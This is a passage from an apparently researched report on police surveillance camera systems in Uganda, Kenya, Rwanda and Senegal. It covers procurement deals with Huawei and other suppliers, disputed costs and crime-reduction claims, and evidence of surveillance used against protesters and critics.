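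The committee's chairman, Mwine Mpaka, also asked why the government's financial model came to US$257 million when the contractor's feasibility estimate had reportedly been US$123 million, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Questions Legality of Digital Number Plate Deal Over $134m Cost Discrepancy* (2026). At the higher figure, the plates would cost twice as much as the original camera project. Sam Mayanja, a government minister, told the committee that the agreement was null and void because it had never met the basic conditions for a binding contract (Serugo, *Minister*, 2026). In an earlier closed meeting, the company had given the committee documents that it said proved the opposite (Ochwo, *Russian firm JSC tables agreement for digital number plates*, 2026).

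On 28 October Museveni met the committee and summoned the company's owners to explain the cost and the gaps in tracking. People familiar with the meeting said the original agreement had not included digital number plates, according to allAfrica's *Museveni Orders Itms Contractor to Explain Cost Increase, Tracking Gaps* (2026).

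## Kenya's police camera system since 2014

Kenya bought a Huawei camera system four years before Uganda did. The purchase followed a terrorist attack on 21 September 2013, when gunmen from al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group, stormed the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi and killed 67 people. In May 2014 the government chose Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, to build a camera and radio system for the police with Huawei equipment. Safaricom sold the system to the government on credit. An essay on the news site Coda Story describes the system as Huawei's first "Safe City" project in Africa.

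### An award without competition

The police had needed new radios for more than a decade before Westgate made the purchase urgent. The Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014), the record of an inquiry by MPs, dates the first attempt to buy them to 2002. That year the company Tetra Radio won a licence to run a radio network for the emergency services, but it never paid the US$5.2 million fee. In 2012 the government held a tender, open only to Chinese companies, for a surveillance and communication system that China was to finance. ZTE won, and Huawei, which had failed the technical evaluation, appealed without success. The head of the public service later cancelled the tender after questions about inflated prices.

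This history fits the argument of the Atlantic Council's *Africa's Demand for and Adoption of Chinese Surveillance Technology* (2023), which uses Kenya as its main case. The paper says that research on Chinese surveillance exports focuses too much on the sellers' motives and neglects African governments' reasons for buying.

In 2014 the interior ministry avoided another competitive tender by inviting only one company, Safaricom. On 24 March the police asked for permission to buy directly, a security tender committee agreed the next day, and Safaricom had the award by 8 May. MPs learned of it from the press, and on 5 June they told the ministry not to sign until they had examined the deal. According to Business Daily's *House suspends Safaricom's security tender*, the MPs objected to the lack of competition, doubted that Safaricom could build such a system and worried about its foreign ownership.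 Vodafone, a British company, held 40% of Safaricom's shares.

Safaricom's chief executive, Bob Collymore, then confirmed to the MPs that Huawei would supply the equipment. This was awkward because, as Ayaga, Njagih and Sunday pointed out in *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender*, the government had disqualified Huawei from the 2012 tender for lacking the capacity to do the work. Safaricom said it chose Huawei because Huawei could deliver within four months and other suppliers could not.

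Kenyan law allowed a direct purchase in an emergency only if other methods were impractical and the buyer could not have foreseen the urgency and had not caused it by delay. The MPs decided that the deal qualified, which is doubtful because the government had already spent twelve years failing to buy a system. They also cited the massacre at Mpeketoni, a town near the coast, but it took place in June 2014, more than five weeks after the award. The ministry made a better, practical argument that the last tender had ended in court and another might do the same.

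In July the MPs recommended that parliament approve the contract. They gave privacy little attention. Consultants who advised them thought people would see the cameras as an intrusion, but called this "a necessary evil in this age of terrorism". The consultants also warned that Kenya had no legal framework for using the footage as evidence.

### The price, and how Kenya paid

Newspapers usually gave the price as 14.9 billion shillings, which left out tax. This covered 12.7 billion to build the system and 2.2 billion to maintain it for five years. Value added tax and excise duty, together 26%, raised the total to 18.8 billion.

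| | Kenyan shillings | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | 14.9 billion | 166 million |
| Price with tax | 18.8 billion | 209 million |
| Cash still owed after payment in spectrum | 12.0 billion | 134 million |

The dollar amounts use the rate in the Treasury's evidence to the MPs, 90 shillings to the dollar. Reporters at the time used slightly different rates. HumanIPO's *Committee approves Safaricom security tender* gives the price before tax as US$169 million, and *Questions over legitimacy of Safaricom's surveillance project* (Matinde, 2014) puts the cost at US$172 million.

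Safaricom was to receive part of the price, which the Treasury valued at 6.75 billion shillings (US$75 million), in spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use. Safaricom told the MPs that it would do the work at cost, as a social responsibility. But it wanted the frequencies for its own commercial 4G network, and getting them before its competitors could be worth more than a profit on the cameras. The communications regulator advised the government to value the spectrum at market prices once the project was complete, and to make Safaricom pay the difference if the spectrum was worth more than what the government owed.

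The government was to pay the remaining 12 billion shillings in four yearly instalments of 3 billion, after a year's grace. Safaricom also told the MPs that it would charge 11.5% interest, which the instalments can't include because they total only 12 billion. If interest began after the grace period, it would add about 3.5 billion shillings (US$38 million).

The MPs also asked about hidden costs and noted an annual fee of 444 million shillings for the use of Safaricom's masts. The fee adds up to 2.2 billion shillings over five years, which matches the maintenance charge, so the two are probably the same payment.

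### What the police received

According to Safaricom's list for the MPs, the purchase included 1,500 high-definition cameras for Nairobi and 300 for Mombasa, the main port. It also included 6,000 handheld devices, 1,000 fixed desktop devices, 600 units for vehicles, 80 base stations, internet connections for 195 police stations, and three operations centres. The price before tax works out to about US$92,000 for each of the 1,800 cameras, but much of that money paid for a telephone and radio network.

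Safaricom (2014) stated that this network would be separate from its commercial one and that only the police would manage it. The company's customer call records are therefore in a different system from the camera footage, a distinction that became important after the 2024 protests.

Jili (2022) reports in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* that the resulting system included 1,800 cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems, links to 195 police stations and a national command centre. The traffic systems are not on Safaricom's 2014 list, so the police may have added them later. The command centre is in the national police headquarters, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project, which supports journalism on China's role in Africa.

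According to a Huawei press release from October 2015, reported in *Kenya smartens up on city communication* (Tredger, 2015), Nairobi had more than 1,800 cameras and 7,600 connected police officers. Both numbers look like contract totals for Nairobi and Mombasa combined. The contract assigned 300 of the cameras to Mombasa, and 7,600 is the sum of the 7,000 handheld and desktop devices and the 600 vehicle units. The release may therefore describe what was ordered rather than what was working.

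The network barely grew afterwards, although the MPs had wanted it to cover the whole country as soon as possible, at an extra cost of about 21 billion shillings. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*, from September 2022, puts the number of cameras at almost 2,000, and Coda Story's essay, written nine years after the launch, gives nearly the same number.

### Facial recognition since 2018

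The government had planned facial recognition from the start, as Matinde reported in June 2014. But the MPs found that nobody had arranged a link to the national registration bureau, which keeps the identity card records, and their chairman urged the Treasury to add one.

The police added facial recognition to their camera network, which could already read number plates, in September 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan police launch facial recognition on urban CCTV network*. The Directorate of Criminal Investigations, the detective branch, was to monitor face-match alerts from Nairobi and Mombasa. Joseph Boinett, then head of the police, credited "a Japanese electronics company". A screenshot that seems to come from the launch shows NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. Kenya's Chinese cameras appear to depend on Japanese software to recognise faces, and this sale may be why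 Ozibo's list shows Japan as a supplier to one country.

In June 2026, however, the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, said that Kenya had no facial recognition database for comparing camera images with government records (Olage, 2026, *Kenya to Link National ID Database with CCTV Cameras*). He said investigators looked through the footage themselves, then circulated pictures of suspects and hoped that someone would recognise them.

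The two accounts are compatible if the 2018 software checks faces only against a watchlist of wanted people and can't search the identity register. But police with a reliable watchlist system would not depend on public appeals as much as Murkomen described. The 2018 system may have been little used or stopped working. Murkomen was arguing for a new purchase, which gave him a reason to make the old equipment sound poor. But a minister who plays down his police force's abilities is not trying to frighten protesters, as the Ugandan police may have been in 2020.

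### What the US$219 million covers

IPS reported the institute's figure of US$219 million for Kenya without a breakdown. The figure seems to cover the 2014 contract and about US$50 million of later purchases, because most reports give the contract price as about US$170 million.

A simpler explanation is that the institute's US$219 million is the price of the 2014 contract, including tax. That price was US$209 million at the Treasury's exchange rate. It was between US$213 million and US$217 million at the rates implied by the two news reports from 2014, which is within 3% of the institute's figure. If this is right, the US$219 million includes nothing bought after 2014. It would also overstate the cost to the public, because the 3.9 billion shillings of tax went from one part of the government to another. And it would include thousands of police radios, although the institute defined its total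 as spending on facial recognition and car tracking.

The figure cannot include everything Kenya has bought from Huawei under the smart city label. In April 2019 the government signed a deal with Huawei for a data centre and smart city systems at Konza, a technology city it is building south-east of Nairobi. Reuters put the deal's value at 17.5 billion shillings, or US$173 million. Together, the 2014 contract and the Konza deal are worth well over US$300 million. However, the Konza money is mostly for computing, so the researchers had good reason to leave it out.

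| Date | Purchase or plan | Supplier | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 (award) | Police cameras, radios and command centre | Safaricom, with Huawei | 14.9 billion shillings before tax |
| September 2018 (launch) | Facial recognition software | Apparently NEC | Unknown |
| April 2019 | Konza data centre and smart city systems | Huawei | 17.5 billion shillings |
| Undated tender | 123 AI cameras and 66 smart gates on transit routes | Unknown | Unknown |
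| June 2026 (plan) | Facial recognition cameras in six cities | None announced | 22 to 25 billion shillings |
| July 2026 (launch) | Biometric identification system for detectives | Unknown | Unknown |

The transit cameras belong to the tax authority, not the police. The Kenya Revenue Authority's tender document, *Smart Gates and Transit Surveillance System*, describes gates and cameras at airports, seaports, border posts and highways, with two dedicated command centres. The system is meant to collect revenue and speed up cargo, but it would use number plate recognition and biometrics. The police and the tax authority could therefore each track a driver crossing Kenya through separate systems.

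### The claim that crime fell by 46%

Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% from 2014 to 2015 in the areas its technology covered. Coda Story traced the figure to a report that Huawei published on its website and has since taken down. Jili, too, compared the claim with the police reports.

The police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi in 2015 and an increase in Mombasa. Across the country, recorded crime rose by about 4%, from about 69,000 cases in 2014 to about 72,000 in 2015. Nairobi therefore did better than Kenya as a whole in the first year, but by 2017 reported crime in the capital had passed its level before the cameras.

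Huawei's number could still be accurate, because the police figures cover whole cities and the company counted only the areas with its equipment. But a steep fall in those areas would be weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. Officials told the MPs that the cameras would go to crime-prone places, and places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway. Thieves may also have moved a few streets away, which would produce a large fall near the cameras and a small one across the city.

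The installation dates also make the crime figures hard to interpret. In June 2014 the plan was to have the system working in Nairobi by December and in Mombasa about a year later. If the work kept to this schedule, Mombasa had few working cameras for most of 2015, so its rise in crime, like Nairobi's fall, is not evidence of the cameras' effect. Police figures also depend on how many victims report a crime, and some of the later increase may come from better reporting.

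Other evidence for the cameras comes mostly from the companies that sold them. Shaka Kwach, head of special projects at Safaricom, credited the system with drastic improvements in criminal investigation and emergency response, according to ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa*. But the Edgelands Institute, an independent group that studies digital surveillance in cities, found little evidence in 2023 that the technology had reduced crime in Kenya, and pointed to youth unemployment as one cause of the increase in crime. In a 2022 survey by Kenya's own National Crime Research Centre, only 4.2% of respondents named technology such as cameras as an effective way to reduce crime, while most preferred community policing.

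The government had bought the system to deal with terrorism rather than theft. In January 2019, four months after the police launched facial recognition, al-Shabaab gunmen killed 21 people at the DusitD2 hotel and office complex in Nairobi. The gunmen were able to cross the most heavily watched city in Kenya and reach their target. This does not prove that the cameras are useless, since nobody knows how many other attacks the police prevented.

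### The protests of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 young Kenyans, organising mostly on social media, began large protests against a bill that would have raised taxes. On 25 June a crowd broke into the parliament buildings, and police shot protesters dead. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body, counted about 60 deaths over the following months. Meanwhile men in plain clothes, often in unmarked cars, were seizing critics of the government. By late December the commission had recorded 82 abductions since June, and 29 of the people taken were still missing.

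Douglas Kanja, the head of the police, denied that his officers were involved in any abduction and said that no police station was holding the missing people. The next day President William Ruto promised to stop the abductions, which suggests he believed that the state had some control over the men responsible.

Activists suspected that the abductors were finding people through their phones, and many blamed Safaricom. An operator can track a phone without cameras because it records which nearby mast carries each call or text message, so these records show roughly where someone has been.

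The most detailed evidence came from an October 2024 investigation by Kenya's Nation newspaper. It alleged that Safaricom had for years given security agencies almost unrestricted access to customers' call records and locations, which helped them track and capture suspects. Much of its evidence came from older cases, including those of terrorism suspects who had disappeared. The investigation therefore supports the claim that the police could track protesters by phone, but it does not show that they found any particular protester that way.

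Safaricom denied the allegations, as it had during the protests in June. It said that it obeyed Kenya's 2019 data protection law and released customer data only when a court order required it. It added that call records do not show a customer's live location, because the company creates them for billing after a call ends. That is true, but a record made a minute after a call still shows roughly where the caller was, and someone who makes several calls a day leaves a trail that an abduction team could use.

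Earlier research makes the allegation more plausible, although it concerns communications rather than street cameras. Privacy International's *New Documents Reveal Kenya's Worrying Attempts to Monitor the Internet* refers to the organisation's March 2017 investigation, which found that the National Intelligence Service operated outside the law and pressured phone companies to give it information. *Regulation of Digital Surveillance and the Impact on Civil Society in Africa*, a July 2025 study from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), documents unlawful surveillance and interception of communications as threats to Kenyan civil society groups.

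In other cases the evidence suggests that social media posts drew attention to the victims. Several young men who disappeared in December 2024 had posted or shared mocking pictures of Ruto, and most came home in early January. It is unclear how the abductors found them, but they could have used phone records or informers, or followed the men. One of the men, a cartoonist known as Kibet Bull, vanished in Nairobi after visiting a senator's office, which would fit a team following him on foot or by car.

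In June 2025 police arrested Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, at his family home in western Kenya over a social media post about the deputy head of the police. They drove him to Nairobi, where he died in custody at the Central Police Station. His death, the best known of that year, added to the anger behind that summer's protests, in which police again killed dozens of people.

The cameras in this case belonged to the police station, not the street network. In July 2026 a protected witness told the High Court that he was instructed to format the station's recording system, which would have erased the footage. He said the order came from the officer commanding the station, according to Capital FM's *Protected witness tells court OCS ordered CCTV footage formatted* (2026). The commander is among those on trial for murder and has pleaded not guilty. Whatever the verdict, the testimony illustrates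 a weakness in the argument that cameras will make policing fairer, because the police control the recordings even when they are the suspects.

The police have also had more direct access to protesters' and journalists' phones. In May 2025 they arrested four filmmakers suspected of working on a BBC documentary about the shootings at parliament. The BBC said the four had not worked on it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found FlexiSPY, a commercial spyware, on two of the filmmakers' phones. Someone had installed it while the police were holding the phones.

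The public evidence for use of the street cameras is weaker. Wakabi's claim to CIVICUS that governments use smart cameras to track protesters applied generally to the countries in the IDS report. No published account of a Kenyan abduction seems to rely on a face match or a number plate log from the police network. Murkomen's description of detectives searching footage by eye suggests that the police used recordings to look for people accused of looting or arson, but couldn't identify most of the faces.

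The police could have used the same network to look for the abductors. Witnesses described cars, and the cameras in Nairobi can read number plates. False plates would have made the search harder, but a log of times and places might still have shown where a car went. The police do not seem to have published the results of any such search. With fewer resources, the BBC analysed more than 5,000 images for the documentary, released in April 2025, and identified members of the security forces who had shot unarmed protesters at parliament.

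### The 2026 plan for six cities

On 14 June 2026 Murkomen announced cameras for Nairobi, Mombasa, Kisumu, Nakuru, Eldoret and Nyeri, with command centres to watch the footage live. *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Murkomen justified them by the rise in pickpocketing, theft and gangs of children in central Nairobi. Ten days later, on the eve of the anniversary of the storming of parliament, the same project had another purpose, to identify and track people who infiltrate protests and commit violence, according to Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest "Goons"* (2026).

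Murkomen's "goons" are men whom politicians hire to loot and destroy property during demonstrations. Kenya does have this problem, and peaceful protesters are among the victims. Cameras can help against hired attackers only if the police want to catch them. In June 2025 journalists in Nairobi saw men with whips and clubs attack demonstrators, apparently with the cooperation of the police. The police said they did not condone such groups.

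The plan would link the cameras to the identity register, as the MPs had wanted in 2014, so police could search the register for a face filmed at a march. The search would compare tens of millions of photographs, so it could return many lookalikes. Murkomen promised that privacy protections would remain and that the cameras would cover only public places, not homes or hotels. But this limit does not protect protesters, because demonstrations take place in public.

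He expected the project to cost between 22 billion and 25 billion shillings (roughly US$170 million to US$190 million), possibly in stages and with private partners. In 2014 Safaricom had estimated about 21 billion shillings for all 45 counties outside Nairobi and Mombasa. The new project covers only six cities, though prices in Kenya have roughly doubled since then. If the government spends the full amount, its spending on police cameras will be about twice the figure in the IDS report.

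Two related schemes followed in July. Murkomen welcomed a new Multi-Biometric Identification System at the Directorate of Criminal Investigations (Ombati, 2026, *Murkomen hails DCI's new biometric, forensic systems*). Such systems usually compare fingerprints and faces, so it could supply the searchable records that the cameras lack, although the launch did not connect the two. Days later, Nairobi's governor, Johnson Sakaja, announced citywide cameras linked to AI and a metropolitan police unit, with training for 2,500 county and national officers (Kamau, 2026, *Nairobi To Get Citywide CCTV, New Police Unit*). It isn't clear whether Sakaja's cameras are part of the national project or a second network in the same streets.

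In June Murkomen said procurement was in its final stages and the six-city system would be in use within three to six months. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have announced a supplier.

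## Rwanda's cameras in Kigali and on the roads

Rwanda is one of the two countries for which the IDS report has no cost figure. Its police run street cameras in Kigali, the capital, and several hundred speed and red-light cameras in the city and on the highways. The government of Paul Kagame, president since 2000, bought them in separate deals with suppliers from several countries. Most of the equipment that the police describe in public is used to monitor vehicles rather than faces.

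### Street cameras in Kigali

In 2018 the Rwanda Information Society Authority, which runs the government's computer projects, asked parliament for 5 billion Rwandan francs (about US$5.8 million) to put 349 cameras in public places in Kigali. The New Times, a Kigali daily that usually supports the government, reported that each site would have three or four cameras, so there would be roughly 90 to 115 sites. The authority planned to cover places where many people gather, main road junctions and an industrial zone on the edge of the city. Antoine Sebera, its chief innovation officer, said the cameras would deter criminals and make investigations easier. He also mentioned the safety of the growing number of high-profile visitors coming to Kigali on business.

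Later accounts suggest that the government went ahead with the purchase proposed in the budget request. Uniview (2021), a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment, dates its work in Kigali to the beginning of 2019, halfway through the budget year. It supplied cameras that operators can turn and zoom, software to manage the video, storage and a wall of screens. By the end of 2019, cameras stood along the capital's main roads, according to Rwanda Today's *Should public worry about privacy of data?* (2020).

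Uniview worked with a partner it did not name, possibly AOS, an affiliate of the South Korean phone company Korea Telecom. A promotional article in The New Times credits AOS with installing cameras with the police in several parts of Kigali. The two companies could instead have worked on separate networks.

The number of cameras now in use is uncertain. A photo caption in Iribagiza's *Rwanda pilots stress buttons in public spaces* mentions emergency buttons at 61 or more camera sites in Kigali. If each site has three or four cameras, as planned, that makes at least 183 to 244 cameras, so the government has probably built at least half of what it proposed in 2018.

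Dan Munyuza, then head of the police, said the cameras followed a presidential directive. Rwanda Today quoted him telling reporters that some of them read number plates and send the results in real time to a command post at police headquarters. Rwanda National Police reported that it showed a central traffic command centre to 18 officials from Kampala's city authority in July 2025. It isn't clear whether the command post and the centre are the same place.

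Uniview's equipment list does not include face-matching software, and the police have spoken about reading number plates but not about recognising faces. The plate readers alone would bring Rwanda within the scope of the IDS report.

The IDS report counts Rwanda among China's customers, and Uniview's own account supports this. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine African countries with Chinese-backed surveillance systems and leaves Rwanda out. But the list also omits Nigeria, the largest buyer in the IDS report, so a country's absence from it is weak evidence that the country has no such system.

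### Speed cameras and fines by text message

The police put up their first speed camera in July 2019 at Kanzenze, south of Kigali, and tried out four more sites in the same pilot phase, according to Rwanda National Police's *How speed enforcement cameras work*. (Rwanda Today dates the first highway cameras to May, but The New Times (2020) also gives July.)

The police made their main purchase on 27 February 2020, when they signed an agreement for more than 500 German-made road safety systems. Rwanda Development Board's *Rwanda, UAE enter partnership to improve nationwide Road Safety* (2020) names the suppliers as Eastern Ventures, which it calls a local company, and Vitronic, which it places in the United Arab Emirates. Vitronic is German, so the deal may have gone through a branch in the Gulf. *The Incorruptible Traffic Cameras of Kigali* (Tabaro, 2023) instead describes Eastern Ventures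 as the Emirati company. Vitronic's *Road Fatalities in Africa* confirms the number of systems.

Drivers call the tall fixed cameras "Sophia", after a humanoid robot that appeared at a technology conference in Kigali in 2019. The cameras measure speed with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, and they can tell apart cars travelling side by side. They allow a margin of 10%, so a driver in a 60 km/h zone gets a fine only above 66 km/h. Police also place mobile cameras between the fixed ones, so drivers who brake for a Sophia and then speed up again may still be caught. At junctions, other cameras catch drivers who run a red light, use the wrong lane or stop on a pedestrian crossing.

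When a camera catches a car speeding, the system texts the owner the amount of the fine and its due date. The owner pays online, and paying late costs another 10,000 francs (about US$8 in 2023). The system must therefore be able to match a number plate to its owner's name and phone number without an officer's help. That is harmless when used for speeding fines, but police could use the same records to identify the owner of any car parked outside an opposition meeting.

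By May 2023 police had a plate reader that automatically checked a vehicle's inspection, insurance and past traffic offences, according to UNECA's *Digitalization of enforcement of road traffic laws in Rwanda* (2023), a presentation for the UN's road safety week. That October the new police chief, Felix Namuhoranye, said the police, insurers, the tax authority and other institutions had set up an information system with all the details about a vehicle. allAfrica also reported his plan for the cameras to detect drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. A picture clear enough to show a seat belt will often also show who is driving.

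Rwanda Today lists five highway routes monitored by cameras, which connect Kigali with the borders of Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. If the cameras log every plate, police could reconstruct most car journeys between the capital and a neighbouring country. Police would learn far less if the cameras keep only pictures of speeding cars. The public descriptions of the speed cameras fit either possibility.

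The police call at least part of this traffic system "Safe City". *Rwanda Safe City*, in which the contractor Tatweer describes its work on the first phase, lists software for reviewing violations, reporting accidents, counting traffic and connecting the police's other systems.

Japan is paying for another part of the network. Japan's aid agency, JICA (2023), planned 50 months of work on traffic control in Kigali, with the national police as one of three bodies in charge. On that schedule, the work would finish around the end of 2027. The project will install traffic lights at 20 junctions and build a control centre linked to the traffic police's system, according to *Japan and Rwanda Signed a Financing Agreement to Introduce Intelligent Transport System*, an announcement from Rwanda's finance ministry (MINECOFIN).

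### What the cameras have achieved

The 2020 agreement aimed to cut road accidents by 80%. Police had recorded 4,661 accidents in 2019, so meeting that target would have meant fewer than 1,000 a year. Instead, accidents rose from about 4,000 in 2020 to 8,000 in 2021 and 8,500 in the first eleven months of 2022, according to police figures in Tabaro's article.

The cameras probably did not cause the increase. Pandemic restrictions kept many people off the roads in 2020, and the police may also have started to count minor collisions, since the figure doubled within a year. But the target was missed by a wide margin.

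Deaths would be a better test because police rarely fail to record them. Road accidents killed more than 1,900 people from 2016 to 2018, or about 630 a year. René Irere, then the traffic police spokesman, told Tabaro that deaths had since fallen and that the cameras were one of several reasons, but he gave no yearly totals. The same article mentions 98 deaths and 46 serious injuries in the first half of 2023. At that rate, deaths would have fallen by about two-thirds. But crashes normally injure many more people than they kill, so the count is probably incomplete. The UNECA presentation acknowledges that Rwanda does not publish its crash data to international standards.

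The same presentation claims a significant reduction in corruption. This is plausible, because officers who no longer stop cars for speeding have fewer chances to ask for or accept bribes.

In Mugiraneza's *Inside Rwanda Police's high-tech shift to safer, smarter policing*, an article on the police website, Oscar Sakindi, the head of the police's information technology department, says that cameras and drones watch "key zones", help detect crime as it happens and supply evidence to investigators. He does not say how many crimes this equipment has helped to solve.

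The promotional article about AOS claims that a robust camera network reduces crime by up to 51%. This figure probably comes from a review by the criminologists Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, who found that crime fell by 51% in car parks, mostly British ones. They found little effect in town centres, which are more like the streets of Kigali.

### The missing cost

The only precise price available for the Rwandan police cameras is the budget request of 5 billion francs, which is planned spending. That is about US$17,000 per camera, including poles, power and fibre-optic cable. The Rwanda Development Board calls the 2020 road agreement "multimillion-dollar" without giving the sum.

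| Equipment | Date | Suppliers | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street cameras in Kigali | From early 2019 | Uniview, AOS | 5 billion francs (requested) |
| Speed and traffic cameras | Pilot in July 2019, agreement in February 2020 | Eastern Ventures, Vitronic | "Multimillion-dollar" |
| Traffic police software | Undated | Tatweer | Not given |

To calculate a total, researchers would need the contracts for the street cameras and road systems, and records of what the government actually paid. The government does not seem to have published the contracts, but the auditor general's reports on the police and the Information Society Authority might record some of the payments.

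Even complete accounts could leave out part of the cost. The Development Board, which promotes investment, described the road cameras as a strategic investment and called Eastern Ventures a "special purpose vehicle", a company that investors set up for a single project. Private investors may therefore have paid for some of the equipment in return for a share of the fines. If so, drivers would be paying for the system, and the investors would earn more when more people broke the speed limit. The terms are not public, and the police descriptions of the cameras don't include the revenue from fines.

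The gap probably makes little difference to the IDS report's total of US$2 billion. If the road systems cost US$50 million, nearly nine times the amount requested for the street cameras, Rwanda would still add less than 3%. Algeria, which has far more cameras, probably accounts for most of the missing spending.

### Safeguards and political use

The government says the cameras protect the public and let police cover more places with fewer officers. John Bosco Kabera, then the police spokesman, told Rwanda Today that the footage travels over a private network that nobody can reach from the public internet, and that internal police procedures regulate its storage. These measures can help keep out hackers, but they do less to prevent abuse by the police, who write the procedures and decide whether officers have followed them.

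Rwanda had no general data protection law when Kabera spoke. It adopted one in 2021. Article 19, a British group that campaigns for freedom of expression, had found that the country's communications law granted sweeping powers of search and surveillance without independent oversight.

Documented cases of Rwandan police using street cameras or plate logs against government critics are hard to find. Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, describes the Kigali cameras as an extension of the state's monitoring of its opponents, which already included cyber-surveillance, threats and violence. That history is a good reason to worry about the cameras, but it does not show how the government uses them. The police came closest to announcing a political use of surveillance equipment in January, probably of 2025, when their spokesman Boniface Rutikanga said that planned drones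 would let officers "monitor large gatherings", The New Times reported. He presented the drones mainly as a tool for road safety.

The evidence of phone surveillance is much stronger. A 2019 report by CIPESA, Wakabi's organisation, listed Rwanda among the governments that had started buying advanced spyware. In July 2021 reporters led by Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, published findings from a leaked list of phone numbers. Customers of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, had apparently selected the numbers as possible targets, and the reporters linked more than 3,500 of them to Rwanda. Being on the list did not mean a phone had been hacked, but tests found traces of Pegasus on the phone of Carine Kanimba. She was campaigning abroad for the release of her father, Paul Rusesabagina, a prominent critic of Kagame then on trial in Kigali. The Rwandan government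 denied having or using Pegasus.

Spyware can reach Rwandans abroad, who are out of range of Kigali's cameras. De Montjoye's *Join Us or Die* (2023), a Human Rights Watch report on their repression, describes surveillance alongside killings, enforced disappearances and abuse of relatives still in Rwanda. Critics inside the country are easier to watch by ordinary means, so the police may have less need of spyware or cameras to monitor them.

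The small number of known camera cases is weak evidence that the police rarely use cameras this way. Much of what is known about Uganda and Kenya came from local newspapers, opposition MPs and police briefings where reporters asked difficult questions. Rwanda has few such sources. When Human Rights Watch investigated a series of killings by the security forces in 2016 and 2017, it found that no local news outlet had reported them and that local rights groups were too afraid to publish anything. Some of those killings had several witnesses, whereas a search of camera footage normally has none outside the police, and the person whose car or face an officer looks up may never learn of it.

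People who do speak up take a considerable risk. After opposition parties published a statement about some of the killings, police called in one of their leaders, Boniface Twagirimana, for questioning on three days in January 2017. Three journalists from the YouTube channel Iwacu TV were in custody from 2018 until a court acquitted them in October 2022, according to Amnesty International. Prosecutors had accused them of spreading false information to turn international opinion against Rwanda, and could bring the same charge over a report on police surveillance.

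## Senegal's Smart Senegal camera programme

Senegal's new government has bought more of the police cameras that its supporters faced as protesters under the previous government. President Macky Sall's government borrowed from China in 2018 for Smart Senegal, a digital programme that included a safe city system from Huawei. Over the next few years, the police put down repeated protests over the prosecution of Ousmane Sonko, the main opposition leader. Sonko's ally Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidency in March 2024, and the new government has since extended the system with money from a West African bank.

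### The programme and its cameras

China had already lent Senegal money for police cameras. In 2012 the government borrowed 225 million yuan (about US$36 million) from China Eximbank for the second phase of an interior ministry radio network, according to *Project ID*, an entry in AidData's database of Chinese aid and lending at William & Mary, an American university. That phase added 59 radio stations and 120 video surveillance cameras in towns.

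Smart Senegal was a much bigger purchase. On 8 February 2018 the government signed agreements for a loan of 1.05 billion yuan from China Eximbank and a grant of 200 million yuan. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan for Phase 1* lists five parts of the project: the safe city system, technology for schools and universities, public service centres across the country, an undersea internet cable, and free wifi in public places. Huawei was the contractor.

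Work began in January 2019 and was due to finish two years later. AidData gives 22 June 2021 as the actual end, but that was the day Sall opened a data centre, so it is weak evidence of when the cameras were ready. The government had drawn the whole loan by the end of 2020, which suggests Huawei had delivered most of the equipment by then.

The fullest public description of the cameras is in *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar* (2025) by Ibrahima Niang, who teaches at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar. He counts nearly 500 smart cameras in 13 cities and six regions, along with five command centres and at least 625 communication devices for the security forces.

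Niang's details don't quite match those totals. He names only four of the five command centres (Dakar, Saly, Saint-Louis and Kaolack), and his list of places has 12 entries, some of them pairs of neighbouring towns, across seven regions. These discrepancies don't change the programme's scale much. Its nearly 500 cameras are about a tenth of the number the IDS report gives for Uganda.

Most of the places are in western Senegal. They include Dakar and its suburbs, the beach resort of Saly, and Touba, a holy city that draws huge crowds of pilgrims every year. Ziguinchor, in the south, is the main city of Casamance, where separatists have fought the state since 1982.

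### What the US$85 million paid for

China Eximbank also lent Senegal US$85 million for a Huawei project separate from the cameras. Niang links this loan to the national broadband project, which the government launched in January 2016. That project extended the government's internal network and built a data centre in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar.

AidData mentions an Eximbank loan of US$83.3 million for the same data centre. The two amounts are within 2% of each other, so they probably refer to the same loan. The confusion with the cameras may arise because AidData treats the data centre as part of Smart Senegal, although AidData's list of the project's five parts doesn't include it.

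The 2018 package paid for the cameras. The loan and grant together were worth about US$200 million when the government signed. AidData is not certain that its record of the lending is complete. Senegal's finance ministry lists a US$150 million Eximbank loan for Smart Senegal, signed in August 2018. This is very likely the February loan of 1.05 billion yuan, which was worth about US$154 million by August because the yuan had weakened. A Boston University database also lists a US$148 million loan for the data centre in 2021, which could be the same loan under another name. If it is separate, Senegal owes Eximbank a good deal more, but the extra debt is for computing rather than cameras.

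The amount of the package spent on the safe city system is not public, but prices in Rwanda and Kenya give a rough range. Five hundred cameras would cost US$8.5 million at the US$17,000 per camera that Rwanda's government budgeted, or US$46 million at Kenya's US$92,000 per camera, which also paid for a large police radio network. The cameras and their control rooms therefore probably accounted for less than a quarter of the 2018 package.

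The institute's announcement, as published by IPS, gives separate amounts only for Nigeria, Mauritius and Kenya. Including the US$85 million in an estimate of Senegal's spending on street surveillance would wrongly add the cost of a data centre, and using the whole 2018 package would wrongly add the cost of an undersea cable and public wifi.

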